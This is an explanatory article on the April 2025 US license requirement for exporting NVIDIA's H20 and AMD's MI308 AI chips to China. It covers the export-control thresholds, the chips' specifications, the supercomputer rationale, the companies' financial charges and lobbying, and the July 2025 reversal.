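# The April 2025 US license requirement for exports of NVIDIA H20 and AMD MI308 chips to China

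## How could the H20 and MI308 be sold to China before April 2025?

In April 2025 the US Department of Commerce told the American AI chip designers NVIDIA and AMD that they needed licenses to export NVIDIA's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. Both chips are processors for data centres, where companies train and run AI models. The two firms had designed them for Chinese buyers after earlier US rules kept their stronger chips out of China, and neither chip had needed a license until that month. In July 2025 the government decided to grant licenses, and by the end of the year it was ready to allow exports of a much stronger NVIDIA chip, the H200.

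The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency behind the requirement, writes and enforces US controls on exports of commercial and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use technical characteristics to define which goods need a license and for which destinations. Goods that need a license can be exported only if BIS approves. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR list of countries under a US arms embargo, and since 2023 BIS had been required to start from a presumption of denial when reviewing license applications for advanced AI chips that involved a buyer there. A license requirement with that presumption is in effect a ban unless the government chooses to grant licenses.

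BIS usually creates a license requirement by publishing a rule. The chip rule of October 2023 came with a 60-day comment period and, for most provisions, a 30-day delay before it took effect. BIS can instead send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that specified exports now need a license. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, urged BIS in April 2025 to send NVIDIA such a letter about the H20, and expected the letter to stop planned shipments at once. A weaker "red flag" letter would only have required NVIDIA to investigate suspicious orders.

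### From the H800 to the H20

The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA's two leading products, the A100 and H100, exceeded both limits. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which Fierce Electronics reported it could still legally sell in China. Because a chip had to exceed both limits to be covered, slowing the interconnect was enough to avoid the controls. Guru3D gives the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

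The H800 proved very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them in under two months. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that closed the gap, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that chips outside the original limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the new rule dropped the interconnect test, so a slower link no longer helped a chip avoid the controls. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but according to IFP, the government told NVIDIA on October 23 to stop exporting the H800 immediately. The chip had been on the market for nearly seven months.

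NVIDIA had a replacement ready within weeks of the new rule. On November 9, 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the company already had samples of three new chips for China, including the H20. The analysts, who write for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, had thought the rule closed every conceivable loophole.

### The 2023 thresholds

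The 2023 rule measures a chip in two ways. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and they make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The speeds on a manufacturer's datasheet normally include that factor already. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with shorter and longer numbers on one scale. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result.

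The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one.

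For data-centre chips the two measures combine as follows. The codes are those of the EAR's control list.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters needed a license to ship chips under the first entry to China. For chips under the second, they could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objected. Chips outside both entries required neither a license nor notification.

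The H20 falls outside both. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists its speed as 148 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers and 296 on 8-bit numbers, and IFP gives the same figures. Either one leads to the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 2,368

296 × 8 = 2,368

That is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the 2,400 line. It is still above 1,600, so the H20 also has to pass the density test. The H20 is a cut-down member of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, like the H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). On a die of that size the density is

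2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

which is under 3.2. The result does not hang on the exact area, because the H20 would reach 3.2 only on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres. Computing power was the tighter constraint. At a TPP of 2,400 the relevant density limit drops to 1.6, and a Hopper-sized die would be far above it. Patel and colleagues described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures, which fits the H20's TPP better than its density, where it had about 9 percent to spare.

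TPP is based on a chip's speed on dense matrices. For the H100, that speed is about 990 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,840, more than three times the upper limit. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros.

IFP interpreted the rules as placing the H20 under 3A991, a much less restrictive entry on the control list, or under the corresponding entry for whole computers. Neither entry by itself required a license for exports to China. Some end-use rules still applied, including one on supercomputers that became the stated basis for the April 2025 letters.

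### What the H20 kept

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. On the other main specifications it equals or beats the stronger chip.

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 16-bit dense | 148 TFLOPS | about 990 TFLOPS |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

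How much the H20's reduced computing power matters depends on the task. An AI chip stores a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) in attached memory and must read them before calculating with them. In training, the chip processes long stretches of text in parallel, so it can use each weight many times per read, and it then does further calculations to adjust the weights. Training speed is therefore limited by how fast the chip can calculate, which makes the H20 poorly suited to it.

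Inference, the running of a trained model, has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole input in parallel, and the load resembles training. In the second, called decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Decode strains memory, as Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It must read the entire cache for each new token, and the cache grows with the length of the text. By Somala's figures, chips typically use only about 10 percent of their computing power while generating tokens, against 30 to 50 percent in training. Memory size also matters, because the space left for caches limits how many users a chip can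 serve at once.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on running large models efficiently, quantifies the difference by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by its memory bandwidth. The result is 74 operations per byte read for the H20 (296 ÷ 4.0) and about 590 for the H100. When a task needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20's weak arithmetic has little effect. Decode at realistic loads falls in that range, while prefill is far above it.

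The H20's memory bandwidth also explains the best-known claim about the chip, that it is over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, which Patel and colleagues made in 2023 and advocates of a ban repeated in 2025. The H20 has 19 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it should be faster by about that much when memory is the limit. The claim doesn't apply to inference as a whole, because prefill runs much slower on an H20. Somala, who favoured a ban, also concedes that software can change which tasks are limited by memory. A technique from DeepSeek shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90 percent, which makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on computing power, though long texts remain limited by memory.

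Interconnect bandwidth matters when a model is too large for one chip, because several chips must then each hold part of it and constantly exchange results, in both training and inference. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that fast links matter most when a large mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, has to answer users quickly. The 2022 rule had led NVIDIA to slow these links in its chips for China. After BIS dropped the bandwidth test, the H20 could have the H100's full 900 GB/s.

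The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth because BIS's stated purpose was to control chips useful for training advanced AI models with military applications. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, but only as a separate component. IFP pointed out that the same memory could still go to China if it was already packaged with a processor like the H20.

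### The MI308

The MI308 is a cut-down chip in AMD's MI300 series, whose main model is the MI300X. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the MI300X at 1,307 TFLOPS for dense 16-bit operations, with 192 GB of memory and 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The MI300X's TPP is therefore about 20,900.

Even without a datasheet for the MI308, we can infer a limit on its computing power from the 2023 rule. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license for China, so the MI308 had to stay below 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits, less than 23 percent of the MI300X's figure. It could still have had more computing power than the H20. The MI300X is a package of several dies, and the density formula counts the total area of all qualifying logic dies. A package with enough area can have a TPP well above 2,400 and still avoid the control if its density stays under 1.6. AMD had no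 reason under the rule to cut the memory, where the MI300X exceeds both NVIDIA chips.

### How many H20s went to China

NVIDIA (2025) reports that it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 products in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, before the license requirement arrived on April 9. These sales made up about a tenth of its revenue for the whole quarter, though they took place in little more than ten weeks. At the price of roughly $12,000 per chip that IFP assumes, NVIDIA sold about 380,000 chips in that period.

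Outside analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated that NVIDIA produced over a million H20s in 2024, and Somala judges that most of them probably went to China. At the same assumed price, they would have brought in about $12 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites another analyst, Claus Aasholm, who estimated that H20 sales were growing 50 percent per quarter. A million H20s have the computing power of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million.

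Chinese demand rose further in early 2025, reportedly because of DeepSeek's new models. Fortune (2025) raised the possibility that firms were also stocking up in case President Trump tightened the rules. At the start of April, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP estimates that this equals about 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double the number already in China. But NVIDIA's sales for the quarter show that it had delivered at most a fraction of these orders when the government imposed the license requirement.

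## What did the government require in April 2025, and why?

On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". NVIDIA disclosed both messages on April 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US-listed companies file after important events. Late that day a Commerce Department spokesperson said the department was issuing new license requirements for the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents. The only reason the spokesperson gave was the President's directive to safeguard "our national and economic security" (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

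AMD followed on April 16 with a *Form 8-K* (2025) confirming that the requirement applied to the MI308. The company said it expected to apply for licenses but could not be sure of getting them. It did not say when it had heard from the government or what reason it was given.

Both companies said the requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to the other countries in Group D:5, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. Besides China, the group had 21 members in practice when the Bureau of Industry and Security counted them in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). Because of the headquarters clause, ByteDance or Alibaba could not avoid the requirement by taking delivery at a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

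### From computing power to bandwidth

According to NVIDIA, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". That description does not include computing power, so a chip that met it needed a license even if its TPP was just under the 2023 limit.

NVIDIA gave no figures, but some came from Intel, which also sells AI chips in China. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* cites a Financial Times report that Intel had told its Chinese clients the week before that a chip would need a license if it reached any one of three limits.

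| Measure | Reported limit | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s | 900 GB/s (NVLink only) |
| Sum of the two | 1,700 GB/s | 4,900 GB/s |

These figures have been reported, but BIS did not publish them. They are more credible because they have the same three-part form as NVIDIA's description. The H20 exceeds both the memory limit and the combined limit nearly threefold, while its NVLink connections alone fall below the input-output limit. The MI308 presumably exceeded the memory limit too, since AMD derived it from a chip with 5,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

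If the figures are right, a slightly slower H20 would still have needed a license. To avoid the requirement, NVIDIA would have had to cut the chip's memory bandwidth by about two-thirds, to just under 1,400 GB/s. Even then, the chip could have had only about 300 GB/s of input-output bandwidth before the two together reached the 1,700 GB/s threshold. Under the 2022 controls, slower links alone had been enough to avoid the license requirement.

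### The legal route

Congress gave the President power over exports of dual-use goods in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), one aim was to restrict exports that could contribute significantly to another country's "military potential". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

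Neither company named the provision behind the new requirement, but NVIDIA's wording suggests it was section 744.23 of the EAR. The company wrote that the government wanted to address the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), lets BIS require a license because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" certain end uses, including a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country.

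Under a general prohibition in the section, any exporter who knows that a chip will go into such a supercomputer needs a license, even if the chip would otherwise need none. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this control in October 2022. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the chip will be used this way, but an exporter that sells to a large cloud company may have little idea which machine each chip will go into. In *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Congressional Research Service notes that the knowledge standard limits firms' liability for what buyers do with their products.

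An "is informed" letter removes that uncertainty because the license requirement then applies regardless of what the company knows about the buyer. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, and if it is given orally, a written notice must follow within two working days. BIS reviews the resulting license applications with a presumption of denial, except in a few cases, such as when a foreign product not subject to the requirement performs the same function.

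Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) concluded that BIS appeared to have sent NVIDIA and AMD "is informed" letters. Neither company mentioned a letter in its filing, but the inference is well founded because NVIDIA's account closely matches the regulation. However, the regulation provides for notices about exports "to a certain end-user", and the requirement NVIDIA described covered every buyer in China. Without the text of the letters, outsiders cannot tell how BIS justified covering every buyer.

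### Speed and secrecy

Miller & Chevalier suggest that BIS chose to send letters so that it could act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on new policy. IFP points out that when plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the December 2024 rule, the Chinese technology company Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

NVIDIA had been selling about $440 million worth of H20s per week before April 9. At that rate, it could have shipped another $1.9 billion worth if BIS had published a rule with a 30-day delay, as it did in 2023. That is about 160,000 chips at IFP's assumed price, and Chinese buyers with pending orders would have had a strong reason to ask for more.

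The secrecy also caused problems. For six days, outsiders debated a decision that the government had already made. On April 14, Hausenloy (2025) wrote in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* that H20 sales would continue, and urged the government to send an "is informed" letter. IFP made the same recommendation the next day and had to add an editor's note when NVIDIA's filing appeared. A letter binds only its recipient, so other companies had to work out the limits from securities filings and from what Intel told its clients. Nobody outside the government could comment on whether 1,400 GB/s was a sensible limit.

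The risk of stockpiling justifies a sudden stop but not keeping the limits private afterwards, because once the shipments had ended, publishing the limits would have given buyers no new chance to stock up. In 2023, the government had stopped H800 exports immediately and still published the thresholds. IFP wanted BIS to follow its letter with an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has dealt with public comments. IFP suggested the rule could either add memory bandwidth to the existing thresholds or cover any data-centre chip packaged with restricted memory.

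### Would the H20s have ended up in supercomputers?

The official reason was narrower than the public debate about the chip. Nellis and Freifeld connect it to the H20's fast links to memory and to other chips, which are useful for joining many processors into one machine. (Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account in July, when he described the control as a bargaining tool in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).)

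The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a computing system that can theoretically reach 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. That volume equals 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet tall.

The number of H20s this takes depends on which of the chip's 32-bit speeds counts. IFP uses 74 TFLOPS, the speed in TF32, a format in which NVIDIA's chips round 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. The H20 reaches 44 TFLOPS in ordinary single precision, which seems closer to the definition's wording.

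200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,703 chips

200,000 ÷ 44 ≈ 4,545 chips

Either number of chips fits in the space. IFP estimates that 2,703 chips need about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles between racks. In the same layout, 4,545 chips would need about 25,700 cubic feet.

The size of the pending orders is IFP's best evidence. To stay below the limit, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have had to spread the 1.3 million chips over at least 494 clusters by IFP's count, or 294 with the higher threshold. AI companies prefer large clusters, because training a big model requires many chips working closely together, so it is hard to believe that they would have kept every cluster that small.

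IFP also argues that Tencent had probably built such a machine already. Its evidence comes from *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), which examines the code that Tencent released in November 2024 with Hunyuan-Large, a large language model. The description accompanying the code names the H20 as the training chip. The training scripts use a communication library that works only with NVIDIA chips, a number format that requires NVIDIA's 2020 generation or later, and a networking feature that NVIDIA reserves for data-centre products. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the scripts alone cannot distinguish an H20 from other recent data-centre chips, so the identification depends on Tencent's description. IFP also concedes that Tencent's instructions cover only fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that follows the main run.

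Tencent also did not say how many chips it used. IFP estimates the number from the amount of computation, reportedly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. With fewer than 2,703 H20s, the training would have taken four to nine months, which IFP considers implausibly long, so it infers a larger cluster. With 4,545 chips, the same calculation gives 67 to 151 days, which are the durations in IFP's footnote. Five months is slow but not implausible, so Tencent could have trained the model on H20s without exceeding the threshold.

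IFP also considers the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 a likely breach, but that conclusion depends just as much on the choice of number format. The H800 has the same 32-bit speeds as the H100, about 495 TFLOPS in TF32 and 67 in ordinary single precision. The cluster's capacity was therefore about 1,010 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit, or 137 in single precision, which is below the limit. Because the H800 is an older chip, the example shows little about H20s except that Chinese labs build clusters of roughly this size.

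The definition is also difficult to apply to inference. The EAR describe a system as components that "operate together to perform a function", and a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled computing cores. A training cluster fits that description. A data centre that serves a chatbot may instead run hundreds of separate copies of a model, each on a few chips, and it is doubtful that these form one system. The supercomputer rationale is therefore stronger for training than for inference, even though the H20 is better suited to inference and weak at training.

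BIS still had grounds for the requirement. It only had to find an unacceptable risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, not prove that a buyer had broken the rules. That finding was easy to defend because three companies that train large models had 1.3 million chips on order.

### Inference and national security

More fundamentally, IFP argued that US controls had not kept up with the growing importance of inference. AI developers now use inference to make models as well as to run them. They have existing models write synthetic training data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and developers train it to favour the successful ones. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they can generate more text before replying. All of these uses depend on generating tokens, which the H20 does faster than the H100.

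IFP adds that China could not easily replace the chip. Huawei's best alternative, the Ascend 910C, reportedly had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and stockpiled parts might be enough for only about a million of them. NVIDIA was short of manufacturing capacity, so it could use any capacity no longer needed for H20s to make chips for American buyers.

The 1.3 million H20s ordered would have about the same 16-bit computing power as Colossus, the cluster of 200,000 H100s belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. IFP describes the orders as over six times the size of Colossus, but that comparison counts chips, which makes the orders look larger than they were. In memory bandwidth, the orders equal about 1.6 million H100s.

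Inference can affect national security through what the models can do or how widely a country can use them. IFP emphasises capabilities, citing a benchmark of cyberattacks on which the best models completed 5 percent of the tasks in late 2023 and a third a year later. Hausenloy emphasises use. With more H20s, China could serve more users, run more AI agents at once and gain more economic value from the models it already had. Hausenloy's argument is mainly about economic competition. It fits the Commerce spokesperson's reference to economic security, but is less closely related to the military potential mentioned in the 2018 law, and even less to supercomputers.

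In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht regards that distance as the best argument against restricting the chip. American policy had aimed to stop China from developing frontier AI, not to hold back its economy, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had told Beijing so in 2024. China planned to use AI throughout its economy, which takes a great deal of inference. A ban on inference chips would suggest that the US had changed its aim, and China might retaliate, for instance by widening its limits on rare materials. Leicht does not firmly endorse exports, but thinks the US had little reason to take that risk while it led the AI race.

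Leicht also gives a counterargument. Chinese companies have a limited stock of strong training chips, some of them smuggled, and use part of it for inference. Every H20 that takes over this work frees a better chip for training. I expect this effect to matter as long as Chinese labs are short of chips, and orders of $16 billion suggest that they were. The effect also doesn't depend on how well the H20 performs in training, so it ties the chip to frontier AI more firmly than the claim that H20s would themselves train the next models. Leicht answers that any limit on China's total computing power is still a limit on its economy.

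### Objections from the chip's design

Under the EAR, a machine counts as a supercomputer based on its total computing power, whichever chips it uses. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, so a buyer needs more H20s than H100s to reach the 200-petaflop threshold, along with more electricity, space and networking.

NVIDIA and AMD had also kept to the thresholds that BIS had set, and had bought materials and signed contracts on that basis. Defenders of the requirement can point out that the thresholds were never the only rule. When NVIDIA designed the H20, the supercomputer control already covered less powerful chips, and BIS could also require a license for them by informing the company. Using that power does not imply that the exporter did anything wrong. These points answer the charge that the requirement was illegal better than the complaint that it was unfair,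 since BIS had not published a limit on memory bandwidth for the firms to follow. The regulation does list "contract sanctity" among the factors in license reviews, which gave the firms an argument for filling existing orders.

Gupta and colleagues object to hardware limits in general because, they argue, better software lets Chinese labs train leading models on weaker chips. Tencent built Hunyuan-Large as a mixture-of-experts model, which needs less computation for its size, and used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on NVIDIA's A100. It also used Microsoft software to split the model across many chips. But American labs can use the same methods on better hardware, so efficiency gains do not remove the advantage of more computing power. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that his company's problem was bans on advanced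 chips, not money. Tencent's model also ran on American chips that the thresholds had allowed, so its example supports tightening the limits as much as abandoning them.

Gupta and colleagues are more persuasive when they predict that chipmakers will respond to each new limit by designing a product that falls just below it. By May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, NVIDIA was planning another chip for China, the B30, with ordinary graphics memory instead of the high-bandwidth memory that made the H20 so useful.

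## What did the requirement cost NVIDIA and AMD, and how did they lobby against it?

Because of the requirement, NVIDIA and AMD had to book charges for chips and parts they no longer expected to sell, and they lost revenue from sales they would otherwise have made. In April, NVIDIA warned investors that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, and AMD warned of up to $800 million.

### Why unsold chips became a charge

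Chip designers commit money to production long before they sell the chips. In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, NVIDIA says that manufacturing can take more than twelve months and that it sometimes places component orders it cannot cancel. If demand then disappears, accounting rules require the company to write down its inventory to what it can still sell for, if that is less than it cost, and to record a charge for purchase commitments it no longer needs. Both reduce profit in the quarter when the outlook changes, even if the company paid for the goods earlier or has not yet paid.

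A charge therefore measures costs, while lost sales measure revenue. Suppose a company spends $4,000 on a chip that it would have sold for $12,000. If the sale falls through and nobody else wants the chip, the charge is $4,000 and the lost sale is $12,000. The company is $12,000 worse off than if the sale had gone ahead. Adding the two figures to get $16,000 would count the same chip twice, because the company would have paid the $4,000 either way.

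### NVIDIA's losses

NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said the charge was smaller than forecast because the company could reuse some materials. NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter. Since the charge reflects costs rather than selling prices, NVIDIA must have been preparing to sell considerably more H20s than that.

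NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products sold, fell to 61.0 percent. The company calculates that the margin would have been 71.3 percent without the charge. NVIDIA still made a net profit of $18.8 billion.

NVIDIA also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8.0 billion in H20 revenue in the next. The blocked sales come to nearly $1 billion per week for the rest of April and about $620 million per week for the following quarter, compared with sales of $440 million per week before April 9. The large Chinese orders reported at the start of April make such a rise plausible, but the figures are NVIDIA's own estimates of what it would have sold.

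Growth elsewhere more than made up for the missing revenue. NVIDIA (2025) reported $46.7 billion in revenue for the quarter to July 27, up 6 percent from the previous quarter, even though it sold no H20s to customers based in China. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. That sale let NVIDIA release $180 million of reserves, reversing part of the earlier charge because the stock was worth more than assumed.

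### AMD's losses

AMD's charge came a quarter later and matched its forecast. AMD (2025) booked about $800 million for the quarter to June 28, which lowered its gross margin to 43 percent from about 54 percent. Without the charge, AMD would have made an operating profit of about $670 million instead of a loss of $134 million. In May, AMD had estimated that it would lose $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025.

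AMD is a much smaller company than NVIDIA, but each company's charge was about 10 percent of its sales for the quarter. AMD recovered far more of its charge than NVIDIA did. In the last quarter of 2025, it released about $360 million of its reserves and sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China (AMD, 2026). That left a net charge of about $440 million for the year.

| | NVIDIA (H20) | AMD (MI308) |
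|---|---|---|
| Charge forecast in April 2025 | up to $5.5 billion | up to $800 million |
| Charge booked | $4.5 billion | about $800 million |
| Gross margin with the charge | 61.0% | 43% |
| Gross margin without it | 71.3% | about 54% |
| Company's estimate of lost sales | $2.5 billion by April 27, 2025, and $8.0 billion in the next quarter | $1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Reserves released in 2025 | $180 million, in the quarter to July | about $360 million, in the last quarter |
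| Licensed sales to China | about $60 million by January 2026 | about $390 million in the last quarter of 2025 |

At IFP's assumed price, NVIDIA's $60 million in licensed sales would amount to about 5,000 H20s, compared with roughly 380,000 sold in the ten weeks before the requirement.

### Lobbying in the spring of 2025

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, led the company's campaign. On April 4, 2025, he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Florida. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), published by NPR on April 9, reported that the White House had since put its planned curbs on the H20 on hold. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said the change came after NVIDIA promised new US investments in AI data centres. That same day, the government told NVIDIA that it needed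 a license.

The White House may have paused the plan for a few days, or the sources may have been wrong. Feng and Allyn also reported that BIS had lost senior staff and was running behind, so a delay alone would not show a change in policy. They could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner. Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China* later cited NPR and the New York Times for the claim that Huang had made his case directly to Trump there, a stronger claim than Feng and Allyn made in April.

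On April 14, NVIDIA announced a plan to build AI servers worth up to $500 billion in the United States. That same day, the government told the company that the license requirement would last indefinitely, so the pledge did not win the exemption NVIDIA wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang was also trying to soften the tariffs Trump planned to impose on semiconductors, which may have been another reason for the pledge.

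Huang then argued against the controls in public. At a trade show in Taipei in May, he called US export controls on AI chips "a failure" and said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. A week later he told investors that the requirement had in effect closed a $50 billion market to American companies.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, made a milder version of the case to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8. She accepted that export controls served national security, but warned that if other countries could not adopt American chips, other suppliers would replace American ones, even if their products were not yet as good.

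### Would a ban hand China to Huawei?

Both firms argued that under a ban China would still build AI, but without American chips. Huawei would gain NVIDIA's customers and could spend the revenue on better products. Chinese developers would also switch from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to Huawei's tools. Because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to use, models tuned for Huawei chips could eventually help Huawei win customers in other countries. In NVIDIA's July 2025 statement, Huang said that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack".

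NVIDIA had a commercial interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong. The company warned investors in its annual report that demand for its products could fall if open models ran mainly on competitors' platforms. Huang was still making the argument in April 2026, when he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

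Critics replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to take over the market. Chris Miller, a semiconductor historian, told Feng and Allyn that China depended on NVIDIA imports because it could not produce the volume it needed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even IFP's higher estimate of about a million was below the number of H20s that Chinese firms had reportedly ordered.

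If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an extra H20 adds to China's total computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. It displaces a Huawei chip only if Huawei has chips to spare. The evidence in 2025 suggested that Huawei was selling all it could make, so exports would have strengthened Chinese AI without doing much to weaken Huawei in the short term. Huang's argument is stronger for later years, when Huawei's production may have grown and developers may have become used to its software.

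Even then, the argument works only if China is willing to keep relying on American chips. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for years, and Chinese officials had reportedly discouraged companies from buying H20s as early as 2024. On this view, American sales could only delay China's switch to its own chips, and would give it more computing power in the meantime. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had kept ordering H20s despite that advice. Their preference for NVIDIA worked against Beijing's policy until the April requirement took away their option to buy H20s.

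### The July decision

Huang met Trump in Washington in July 2025 and then travelled to Beijing. On July 14, NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had "assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted".

Officials gave several reasons for the decision. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued, much as Huang had, that American firms should compete with Huawei in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, but keep back the best products. He also connected the sales to a trade deal on magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the control as a bargaining tool.

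These explanations are compatible, since a government can give up a control for a concession and also believe that the exports will help American firms. They are harder to reconcile with the reason given in April. If the H20 posed an unacceptable risk of ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, neither rare earths nor competition with Huawei would reduce that risk. A license can reduce it by limiting who may buy the chips and how they may use them, but officials did not mainly justify the decision that way.

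The claim that Huang's lobbying changed Trump's mind is an inference from the order of events. Huang's meetings with Trump are on record, and officials publicly adopted his main argument. Finance Magnates, summarising the New York Times, also describes an effort to reach Trump through intermediaries, including financial advisers and former Trump officials. But Washington was negotiating with Beijing at the same time, and on July 2 it had lifted separate export controls on chip-design software without any comparable campaign by Huang.

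The two decisions also differed legally. The Commerce Department lifted the license requirement for the software, S&P Global reports, but for the H20 it promised licenses, so NVIDIA still had to apply. On August 5, AMD left the MI308 out of its sales forecast because the government was still reviewing its license applications. NVIDIA says the first H20 licenses came in August, though Fortune (2025) dates them to July. They covered only "certain H20 products" for "certain China-based customers". In 2026, NVIDIA still described its H20 revenue as sales made under those licenses.

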